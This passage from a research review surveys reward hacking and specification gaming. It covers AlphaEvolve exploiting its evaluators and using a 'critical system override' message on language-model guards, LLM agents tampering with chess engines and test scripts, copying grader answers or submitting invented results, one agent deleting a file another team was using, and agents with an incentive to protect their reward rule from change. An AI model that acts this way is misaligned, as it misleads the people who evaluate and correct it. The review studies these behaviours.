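GasStationManager suggested planting statements known to be false among the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the developers know that the checker is faulty. They could also include both a statement and its negation and see whether the prover "proves" both. Unlike a second checker, this method can reveal an error that every available checker shares.

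The test only works if the prover tries to prove the planted statements, and Rute doubted that a language model would attempt an obviously false one. GasStationManager also worried that if developers discarded each model that exploited the checker on a planted statement, the surviving models might be those that exploit it only on statements that don't look planted. Selection would then weaken the test, though this was speculation.

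GasStationManager also suggested having a second language model read each proof without using Lean. In a small trial, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both spotted DeepSeek's unfinished step. They also rejected a different proof that had passed the checkers, after struggling to follow some of its commands. A model used this way could flag suspicious proofs for closer inspection, but would be a poor replacement for the kernel.

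### Whether the statement is the right one

Even a perfect kernel only confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be what the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows the numbers to be zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would eventually notice this mistake because they couldn't prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the proof passes and nothing looks wrong. For example, any theorem about objects that meet an impossible condition is true because no such objects exist.

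Fermat's Last Theorem is a favourable case because its statement fits on one line. People wrote that line, and comparator confirmed that Claude's agents had proved it. The agents wrote many of the definitions used in the proof, but the statement does not depend on them, so a bad definition could not change what the theorem means.

Other statements are much harder to inspect. The company Axiom used AI to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Xena reports that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since many wrong definitions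 would make it false.

That evidence is weaker if the same system can revise both the definitions and the proof, because it could adjust a definition until the checker accepts a proof. Nothing suggests that Axiom's system did so. But an optimizer that writes its own definitions can influence its specification, even if it cannot alter the kernel. Comparator prevents this only if people have checked the trusted statement and everything it depends on.

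A paper may also come with Lean code that proves less than its main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of the 290 results that Xena counts as having code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. The kernel had checked the code correctly, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" to cover the whole paper would have been mistaken.

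*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one, so Lean's acceptance doesn't guarantee that the written argument is correct. This doesn't undermine the theorem, because the Lean proof establishes the same statement by another route. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no program can do. No automatic tool can therefore guarantee a faithful translation in every case, although people can still check a particular statement.

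### Keeping the domain closed

The rules of Go already limit what a player can do, but Lean's users have to limit the prover themselves by deciding where its code runs, which checkers to use and who writes the statement to be proved. They also have to keep the checkers up to date, as the week-old copy of nanoda showed.

The size of the proofs makes checking them harder. Xena reports running out of memory while compiling the Fermat proof, and finishing only after Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura reports that the Lean community is now proposing libraries of more than a billion lines, which are too large for the current method of running external checkers. Unless the checkers improve, people using those libraries may have to rely on the kernel in the same process as the prover's code, where tampering is possible.

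## Wrong scores in closed settings: CoastRunners and AlphaEvolve

Keeping the scorer out of reach does not help if the score rewards the wrong thing. The best-known example is from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI were training reinforcement-learning agents on CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats around a course. Human players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and none directly for getting around the course. The researchers assumed that the points would reflect progress in the race, so they used them as the reward and included the game in an internal benchmark.

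OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It steered in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as it came back. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but circling earned more points than completing the course could. On average, the agent scored 20 percent higher than human players.

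The agent could only steer the boat. It could not change how the game scored it, and the game counted every hit correctly. This was specification gaming, because the flaw was in the specification. Further training would not have sent the boat back to the course, since hitting targets in the lagoon scored more points.

Points for targets are a kind of shaping reward, a small reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn. DeepMind's Krakovna and colleagues point out that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest potential-based scheme, designers give every position a value and reward the agent at each step with the change in value, so a boat that circles back to its starting point earns nothing overall. In CoastRunners, the boat earned more points on every lap of the lagoon. Dharna and colleagues doubt that it would have circled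 forever on a course with no lagoon or with a slightly different layout of targets. The same scoring rule might therefore have looked fine on another course.

### How AlphaEvolve scores its candidates

The OpenAI researchers used a score that someone else had written for human players. Mathematicians who write their own scores and know exactly what they are looking for have had similar trouble. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, most of which ask for a mathematical object that is as large, small or tightly packed as possible.

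AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs. A language model writes variations on the better ones, and an evaluator, normally code that the user supplies, runs and scores each new program. The highest-scoring programs become the starting point for the next round. In most of the experiments, the programs were themselves search methods. The evaluator gave each one a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scored it by the best object it found.

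One problem is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. If the spheres have radius 1, their centres must be at least 2 apart, so the evaluator added a penalty of 2 − d for every pair of centres whose distance d was less than 2. A total of zero means the arrangement works. Computers round numbers, so the researchers accepted totals below about 10⁻²⁰ and then proved that an exact arrangement existed nearby. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 spheres to 593. It also placed 112 points on a 64 × 64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle, which other researchers had tried to do for many months without success. Across the 67 problems, it matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several.

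The evaluator has to run the candidates' code, so the setting is closed only if that code cannot reach the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues report several exploits, but none in which a program altered the code that scored it.

### Exploiting the verifier

Georgiev and colleagues' first problem involved an integral, the area under a curve. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integral numerically. Every run eventually found a highly irregular function for which the estimate was wrong and the score impossibly high. The researchers would now allow only step functions of limited height with steps of fixed width, a restriction that led to new records on related problems.

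AlphaEvolve also exploited a mistake in the scoring formula. The problem was to find how few triangles a large network can have if it contains a given share of all possible links. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each one as a point, with link density on the horizontal axis and triangle density on the vertical axis, then joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a smaller area underneath. Alexander Razborov had already proved the minimum triangle density for each link density, and AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the area under the curve of those minimums, which no real set of networks could achieve.

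The curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. A network with half of all possible links can avoid triangles entirely, while one with two-thirds of them must have a triangle density of at least 2/9. Halfway between, at a link density of 7/12, the straight line gives a triangle density of 1/9, or about 0.111, but Razborov's formula gives a minimum of about 0.119, so no network can match the line's value there. AlphaEvolve had spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible.

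The researchers repaired the score using the facts that removing links never adds triangles and that adding links raises the triangle density by at most three times the increase in link density. The new evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, and measured the area beneath all of them. None of these lines can fall below the true curve. In the example, the two points now give only an upper bound of 2/9 on the minimum at 7/12, and AlphaEvolve has to find a better network near 7/12 to lower that bound. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

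Speed can also make a verifier unreliable. For a problem about where a function last changes sign, Georgiev and colleagues found that a fast verifier that rounded its numbers was less accurate than a slower one that used exact fractions. They blocked some exploits in advance. When they asked for a polygon in which certain distances between corners were nearly equal, they divided the error by the square of the shortest side so that squeezing corners together would not improve the score. When they asked for infinitely long cylinders that all touch, they required the contacts to lie inside a box, because nearly parallel cylinders could otherwise score well through rounding errors far away.

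Two experiments used a cheap language model as part of the test. In one, a program had to identify a hidden function and could pay to ask the model, which had been given the function, simple questions about it. The researchers had told the model never to reveal the function, but AlphaEvolve found wordings that made the model state it in an answer, and the best programs then focused on extracting it quickly. Restricting the answers to yes or no stopped this. The model still got many of the harder questions wrong, and the final programs were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

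The other experiment was a logic puzzle with three doors, hiding $0, $100 and $110, and three guards, played by language models, who were supposed to follow different rules about telling the truth. AlphaEvolve quickly found questions that would always lead to the $110 if the guards kept to their rules, but the models made logical mistakes, and winnings averaged $83. Clearer wording helped a little. AlphaEvolve then tried manipulating the guards, and eventually announced a "critical system override" and ordered them to tell the truth, which raised the average to $110.

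The evaluator counted the winnings correctly throughout, but the message changed how the guards behaved, and the guards were part of the test. A setting with a language model that follows written instructions is less closed than it looks, because an optimizer can influence the test by writing to the model, without changing any code.

### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

Dharna and colleagues divide cases like these by whether researchers need to fix the reward or the environment. With a flawed reward, the agent uses the environment as intended but earns points for the wrong thing. A flawed environment has a bug or a missing rule that lets the agent avoid the challenge, even if the reward is reasonable.

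The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a test in which a team of agents fights small battles in the game StarCraft II, produced an example of each. Its designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including damage to their shields. Some enemies' shields grow back, and the agents learned to let the shields recover and damage them again instead of killing the enemies. In other experiments without these intermediate rewards, the agents learned to walk out of the area where they controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in program then took over and fought the battle quite well.

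The researchers treated the second exploit as a flaw in the environment and stopped the built-in program from intervening. The researchers could instead have penalized the agents for leaving the area. Dharna and colleagues would then have called the exploit a flaw in the reward, so they accept that the boundary between the two kinds of flaw is fuzzy. Both specifications were flawed, but the agents did not influence the scorer in either case, and it recorded real damage and real victories.

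### Why effort moves to what the score measures

Sometimes a flawed score leads to less strange results than the burning boat in CoastRunners. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that leave exactly one square uncovered in every row and column of an n × n grid. The answer is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up, or 2,112 when n is 2025. They asked for a program that worked for every n, but tested it only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve's programs found the best tiling for perfect squares, but one whose performance the researchers plotted was inconsistent for other values of n.

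Economists know this pattern from employment. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that people with several tasks move their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI. They assume that:

- at least two qualities of the work matter;
- the evaluation measures fewer qualities than matter;
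- the agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation;
- the agent has a limited amount of effort to divide.

They also assume that more effort always improves a quality, but by less and less.

Each quality i is worth w_i to the designers, and each measured quality has a weight r_i in the evaluation. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how far the evaluation, rather than the designers' real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent acts as if a measured quality were worth λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i and an unmeasured one were worth (1 − λ)w_i. The model does not require the agent to calculate these values.

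Suppose a programming agent has 100 units of effort to divide between making code fast, which the evaluation measures, and making it readable, which the evaluation ignores. The designers give both qualities a weight of 1, and the evaluation gives speed a weight of 1. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. If λ is 0.5, the agent acts as if speed were worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and readability 0.5. The agent does best when one more unit of effort would add the same value on either task. With square roots, that means dividing effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, 1 and 0.25, so speed gets 80 units and readability gets 20.

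| λ | Effort on speed | Effort on readability | Score (speed only) | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 13.42 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 9.95 | 10.95 |

As λ rises, the score improves by about 40 percent while the value of the work falls by about 23 percent. The agent can't change the weights or the list of measured qualities in this part of the model, so the loss comes entirely from what the evaluation leaves out. CoastRunners is close to the extreme case. The agent learned only from points, which puts λ near 1, and it made no effort to finish the race.

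Wang and Huang suggest predicting such failures by dividing the weight the agent acts on for each quality by that quality's true value. At λ = 0.5 this index is 1 for speed and 0.5 for readability, and the quality with the lowest index loses effort. Their further claim that a measured quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort is not always true. If the evaluation gave speed a weight of only 0.5, its index would be 0.75, but it would get about 69 units of effort instead of the ideal 50 because the index for readability is lower. Designers therefore need to compare the indexes with one another rather than with 1.

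Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as a structural result that no training method can avoid. The result depends on one of their assumptions, that the evaluation omits something that matters. In Go, only the win matters and the rules measure it, so the result does not apply to AlphaZero. Most other work is hard to evaluate without omitting something that matters.

### When a bad score is cheap to fix

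A defender of the access explanation can reply that none of these failures did much harm. The designers saw a bad result, changed the score and tried again. OpenAI called the boat's behaviour harmless and amusing in a video game. Setting up a problem for AlphaEvolve usually took a few hours at most, so an invalid answer wasted little time. Dharna and colleagues describe an equally easy repair to an agent that Whidden trained to play Pokémon Red. Whidden rewarded it for reaching unfamiliar screens, and it stayed in the first town, where moving water and flowers kept producing slightly new images. Raising the threshold for what counted as new was enough to get it exploring again.

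The reply works when designers can recognize a bad result and repeat the run. Recognizing one often requires more than reading the score. In the StarCraft experiments, rewards were rising, and the researchers thought training was going well until they looked at the agents' behavior. In another case from Dharna and colleagues, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack had to descend several levels to find a character called the Oracle. The scorer recorded success in 40 percent of its attempts, far more than for earlier methods. The researchers examined the games and found that the agent had stayed on the first level and eaten a mould that causes hallucinations. Monsters then took on random appearances, and whenever a nearby one looked like the Oracle, the scorer recorded a success.

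An impossible score is easy to spot only when the limit is known. In the triangle problem, people could spot the error using Razborov's theorem. On an open problem, a score slightly better than is actually possible would look like a discovery. Designers can guard against this by checking the final answer with a slower, stricter method than the one that guided the search, as Georgiev and colleagues did when they retested some polynomials at many more points. A proof checker can serve the same purpose. Such checks suit mathematics, where an object that passes has the property in question, but there may be no comparable test for whether code is readable or advice is wise.

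Repairs can also have side effects. Suppose the programming agent's work has a third quality, security, worth as much as the others. With λ at 0.9 and only speed measured, readability and security each get about 1 unit of effort. If the designers notice the unreadable code and start measuring readability with the same weight as speed, the total value rises from 11.9 to 14.8, so the repair is worthwhile. But the effort spent on security falls by half, because readability now competes for it too. Wang and Huang compare repeated repairs to a game of whack-a-mole. In their model, the repairs end once the designers have measured everything that matters with the right weights, so the comparison holds only when there are too many qualities to measure.

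They argue that tools make the list much longer, because every pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check and 20 tools give 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share that designers can check shrinks towards zero. But this argument counts every interaction equally, and one good test of the finished product may catch faults in many of them.

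A repaired score may also fail against a stronger optimizer. Earlier algorithms had not found the hallucination trick in the same NetHack task, so its scoring had seemed sound. Dharna and colleagues advise developers to keep distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing. Maier, Maier and David (2025) make a more general argument in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, whose title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They argue that developers can never state their intentions perfectly, and cannot know in advance how far they can optimize a stand-in before it starts to work against those intentions. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on how far they optimize.

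In AlphaEvolve's experiments, going past that point took a few hours of computing, and the researchers learned where the score was wrong. Maier and colleagues' argument matters much more where the first failure does lasting damage. Dharna and colleagues mention learned controllers for fusion reactors, where nobody would want to discover a faulty score by running the actual reactor.

The reply also depends on the setting being closed, because an agent in the open world might hide a bad result or prevent the repair. Wang and Huang conjecture, with only a partial formal analysis, that agents above some level of capability will begin to degrade their evaluation rather than merely game it.

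## Language models that can reach the chess program or the grading code

In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told language models to beat a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer that held the game. Some of the models interfered with the chess program instead of trying to outplay it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) names OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 among them, and *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) mentions models that replaced the engine with a dummy.

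AlphaZero pursued the same goal in the same game, but it could only choose legal moves. The language models could also act on the computer, which gave them access to the scorer, and some of them used that access, as the access explanation predicts.

The language models differed from AlphaZero in more than their access. AlphaZero learned only from the results of games. Language models are general systems that knew a good deal about computers before anyone asked them to play, and *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) points out that nobody designed them around a search of possible moves. AlphaZero's goal was a number produced by the rules, whereas the language models had an instruction in English, which may leave open whether a win against a disabled opponent counts. Their opponent was also nearly unbeatable. A model with almost no chance of winning by legal moves has little to lose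 by trying something else, and the same model might play fairly against a weaker engine.

So the experiment is good evidence that some models will interfere when they can, but it does little to show how much of the interference comes from access. A better test would change the access or the model while keeping the task and instructions the same. Several benchmarks from 2026 come closer to this.

### Editing the tests and looking up the answers

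These benchmarks count two kinds of behaviour, which have different implications for the two explanations. *EvilGenie* (2025), an earlier benchmark of cheating on programming problems, allows both. The agent works in a folder that contains its solution, some test cases and the script that runs them. It can tamper with the scorer by editing the script so that the tests always pass. It can also write a solution that looks up the expected answers instead of working them out. In that case the script works as designed, and the fault is in the specification, which rewards a right answer however the solution got it. To catch such solutions, the designers held back up to ten test cases per problem without telling the agents.

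Both explanations predict that agents will look up answers when the score rewards it, so only tampering can distinguish between them. Most of the benchmarks nevertheless combine tampering and looking up answers into a single rate of "reward hacking" or "cheating", so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents often tamper.

Even the combined category is hard to apply. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes an agent that often wrongly assumed the answers to a coding contest were on its computer and wrote code to read them. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because the agent might have learned to do this by cheating in training, but conceded that it was unclear whether looking for answers that don't exist is cheating.

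Figures for tampering alone are scarce. Prasad and colleagues cite a benchmark by Atinafu and Cohen in which agents had access to the evaluator and manipulated it in about half of the episodes. That rate is high, and it supports the access explanation more directly than any of the combined rates do.

### Taking the opportunity away

Thaman tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on long practical tasks, such as searching computer logs, processing data and speeding up code. The agents could run programs and use files. Thaman told them to complete the task and did not mention cheating, and each task had an honest solution. Thaman's grader ran outside the agents' workspace and recomputed the answers on hidden data, so an agent could tamper with a check inside its workspace but could not alter the recorded grade.

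Tampering is one of six kinds of exploit that the benchmark counts, and two of Thaman's examples involve other kinds. In the first, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. It came across a file intended for the grader and copied the answers from it in two steps. In the second, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a machine-learning model and report its performance. It inferred that the automatic check was shallow and submitted invented results without a working model. The results passed the check, but Thaman's hidden grading detected the exploit.

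Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit, for example by removing the grader's files from the workspace. The exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 percent, which implies a drop from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs. The agents succeeded at the tasks as often as before, and o3 solved the log task without an exploit once the answer file was gone.

This comparison kept the models and tasks the same while changing the opportunities, which the chess experiment did not do. It favours the access explanation if "access" covers anything an agent can exploit. In the log task, however, Thaman removed information that the agent could read, and the agent never had any control over its real grade, so the result is less informative about agents that can rewrite the scorer.

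The models also differed under identical conditions, from no exploits for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture as R1-Zero and went through the same initial training, had a rate of 0.6 percent. After that initial training, DeepSeek trained V3 mostly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Thaman notes that the two models differ in everything that followed the initial training, so reinforcement learning may not be the whole cause. But because the models had the same access and the same starting point, the later training is the likely source of the difference.

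Models with exploit rates near zero on these tasks exploited the harder versions more often. Thaman suggests that training against cheating works only while an honest solution remains manageable.

### Shortcuts planted in games

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, studied difficulty more directly. They took 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship, and gave each player a simulated file system in which they had planted opportunities to cheat. Software recorded automatically whether the player used them. There were four kinds:

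| Planted opportunity | Average rate across 12 models |
|---|---|
| A bug in the game's code | 34.8% |
| A file with the opponent's instructions | 17.5% |
| A file with the solution | 12.7% |
| A file whose contents the opponent will read | 3.8% |

Each rate is the share of three-game series in which the model cheated at least once. None of the four let the player change how the game awarded a win, so the cheating was almost entirely shortcuts. The software also counted any player that opened the solution file as cheating, whether or not it used the contents.

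The last kind most resembles interfering with the opposing chess engine, because the player writes something to steer its opponent. Seven of the 12 models never did this. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did it in 31.4 percent of its series, by far the highest rate, but had the lowest rate of exploiting bugs, at 8 percent. A low rate of one kind of cheating may therefore not mean a low rate of another.

Averaged over the four kinds, the rates ran from 8.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

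Roth and colleagues made some of the games harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and most of the models cheated more as the difficulty rose. This supports the suspicion that facing a nearly unbeatable engine encouraged interference in the chess experiment. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning had little effect, and the Claude and Gemini models even cheated less under higher stress. When a model played ten Wordle games in a row and could remember the earlier ones, it almost always cheated again after cheating once.

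### A read-only evaluator with a flawed score

BaitBench, by Prasad and colleagues, found the highest overall rate of the three 2026 benchmarks. The agents had to build statistical models that made good predictions on a public set of test data. They could run the evaluator but not edit it, and the shortcuts were in the data.

One task contained several measurements from each of many sources, such as devices. Suppose one device always reads 5 units too high, for reasons that the other data about it don't reveal. The same devices appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can get an excellent public score by looking up each device's earlier readings and correcting for errors like this one. The lookup is useless on a hidden test with new devices, where only what the agent has learned about devices in general will help.

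Seven agents each did 180 runs, and AI judges classified 57.1 percent of the runs as reward hacking. The rates ranged from 20.8 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because it was often inactive, logging no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it logged experiments, the rate was 46.8 percent.

In BaitBench, as in CoastRunners and AlphaEvolve, the score was flawed but the scorer was protected. Whether the agents were cheating is debatable. In half of the runs, they were told to improve the public score and were not warned about shortcuts of this kind, so an agent that used the device's identity was arguably doing its job. The other half is better evidence of misconduct, because the instructions warned against such shortcuts and agents still took them in 54 percent of runs. In the runs that both judges classified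 as reward hacking, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem at least 88 percent of the time.

Hopeless tasks do not always provoke cheating. In a third BaitBench task, the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could predict them, and the right response was to report that there was nothing to find. The cheating rate was only 16.3 percent, against 82.5 percent on the task with repeated sources. The judges were fairly lenient on this task, letting agents read the test labels as long as the final solution did not exploit them. Even so, many agents accepted a poor score when they could have cheated to get a good one.

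### Telling agents not to cheat

If models cheat because their goal is badly stated, telling them not to cheat should help. On average it does, but the effect varies widely. The warning in BaitBench cut the average cheating rate by 6.2 percentage points, mostly because GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1 to 59.4 percent. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no noticeable difference. In the text games, an explicit ban reduced cheating by all five models that Roth and colleagues tested, but did not eliminate it.

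*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that instructions had a much larger effect in cybersecurity exercises. Across 22 models and 23 tasks, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent when the instructions listed the prohibited behaviours and said that cheating would mean automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under stricter instructions than without them.

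Some rules are easier to follow than others, which may explain the gap between the two studies. An agent can tell whether it has searched the internet for a published solution, but to obey a warning about misleading patterns in data, it has to recognise that its own best result is misleading. Neither study tested this explanation, and the studies also used different models and tasks.

Kouremetis also reports that as the instructions became stricter, the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the systems that ran the test. A ban may therefore reduce the number of shortcuts while increasing the share that involve systems close to the scorer.

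### Equal access and unequal conduct

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the widest comparison so far. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over the same 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 percent, followed by xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9 percent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0 percent, so models from one company can differ almost as much as models from rival companies.

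Besides tampering with the scorer, Gray Swan's definition includes reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. Faisal also reports wide margins of error. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1 percent, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the order of the best models is uncertain. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. These caveats could not plausibly explain the gap between rates of 0.8 percent and 62.8 percent.

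Access alone does not determine whether a model tampers, because models with equal access behave differently. The evidence is also against the explanation that models with low rates simply lacked the ability to find a way to cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested on its cybersecurity exercises attempted to cheat some of the time, but that more capable models did not do so more often. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* concludes that the way developers train a model substantially influences this behaviour. The differences between models were also much smaller than in Gray Swan's results. A Chinese news report, 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, gives rates for the five models from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4.

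Training can produce this behaviour. Anthropic's *training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a large model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on many tasks whose scoring it could exploit. The researchers regard this as a plausible outcome of a real training run if the developer made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

It would be a mistake to treat the rate from one benchmark as a fixed property of a model. Four models took part in both the text games and BaitBench:

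| Model | Text games | BaitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.0% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | 62.2% |

The two columns count different things, so only the order of the models can be compared between them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the second best of the four in the games and the worst in BaitBench. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate in the games and the highest in AISI's tests. A good result from Gray Swan should be read with the same caution. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, which shares the Astra name with GPT-6.2 Astra, took unauthorised actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

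Agents are also more likely to cheat after seeing other agents do it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, but had no earlier submissions to look at, 33 percent cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. The behavior carried over to a new problem, where the cheating rate was 70 percent among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent among those that had seen nothing.

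A low rate of cheating is less reassuring when many agents work at once. If each of 100 independent runs has a 0.8 percent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55 percent. Runs are not independent when agents share their work, as OpenAI found in its July 2026 cybersecurity test. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

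## Small simulated worlds where the agent can change its own reward

In a small simulated world, researchers can train an agent from scratch, define success exactly and choose which actions can affect the scorer. They can then keep all of this fixed and change only what the agent learns to maximize. Language models, by contrast, come to a test with a great deal of prior knowledge and may interpret instructions in unexpected ways. Much of the work in simulated worlds dates from 2017 to 2021 and used agents that were very weak by today's standards, but it includes some of the cleanest tests of how an agent behaves when its goal is exact and it can influence its scorer.

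### How to draw an incentive

Everitt and Hutter look for reasons an agent might tamper with its reward by drawing a causal influence diagram. A square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for a reward it tries to maximize, and a circle for anything else, such as the state of the world or the settings of the reward function. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

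In a closed game with two moves, the agent sees the position S₁ and makes a move A₁, which leads to a new position S₂. A second move, A₂, leads to S₃. The rules, Θ, assign a reward to each position, so the game's diagram has an arrow from Θ to every reward. From the first move, the solid arrows lead to reward along two paths, A₁ → S₂ → R₂ and A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃, and both run through the position on the board. No arrow leads into Θ, so the agent cannot get reward by changing the rules.

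If the agent can edit its reward function, the diagram needs a separate Θ for each step, because the function may change. Each Θ has an arrow into the reward for its own step and another into the next Θ. A new arrow from A₁ to Θ₂ creates the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, so the agent can now get reward by changing the reward function as well as the position.

The test is whether a path of forward-pointing arrows runs from one of the agent's decisions, through the scorer, to a reward. Without such a path, the agent has no incentive to influence the scorer, however capable it is. A path means the agent may have an incentive but doesn't prove it, because an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum in every state would gain nothing by editing it. The test also depends on the diagram including every arrow. A designer who didn't know about the bug in Super Mario would have drawn a diagram with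 no such path.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter apply the test to a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. At each step the agent receives

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The intended settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Each setting has a tile on the grid, and stepping on the tile switches the setting between +1 and −1.

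Suppose the agent can bring in one diamond and two rocks. With the intended settings, the diamond alone earns 1 per step, while all three objects together earn 1 − 2 = −1. If the agent first steps on the rock tile, all three together earn 3. A standard agent maximizes the reward it will actually receive, so its best policy is to make both settings +1 and collect everything.

Everitt and Hutter's first remedy, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is current-reward-function optimization. The agent predicts where each plan would lead and evaluates the whole plan with its current reward function. At step k, it sums R(S_t; Θ_k) over future steps t, whereas a standard agent sums R(S_t; Θ_t). The plan that begins with the rock tile now scores −1 per step instead of 3, because the current function still penalizes rocks. The agent therefore no longer benefits from stepping on the tile, though it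 can reach it as easily as before.

Everitt and colleagues tried this in a version of the grid where movable words state the reward rule. The rule correctly rewarded diamonds at first, and the grid held more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent soon learned to push the word that determined the reward and then collect rocks. An agent that used the current rule left the word alone. The standard agent received more reward but was much worse at collecting diamonds.

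This small experiment belongs in the disputed cell of the grid of explanations because the goal was exact and the agents could tamper with the scorer. The standard agent did tamper, as the access explanation predicts. The other agent, with the same access, did not, so the outcome also depended on what the agent was built to maximize.

### Incentives that remain

An agent that judges plans by its current reward rule has no incentive to replace that rule with a more generous one, but it may still have an incentive to protect it. Changing the rule now will alter what the agent does later, so an agent that anticipates this has a reason to prevent the change. In the diagram, the path is A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃.

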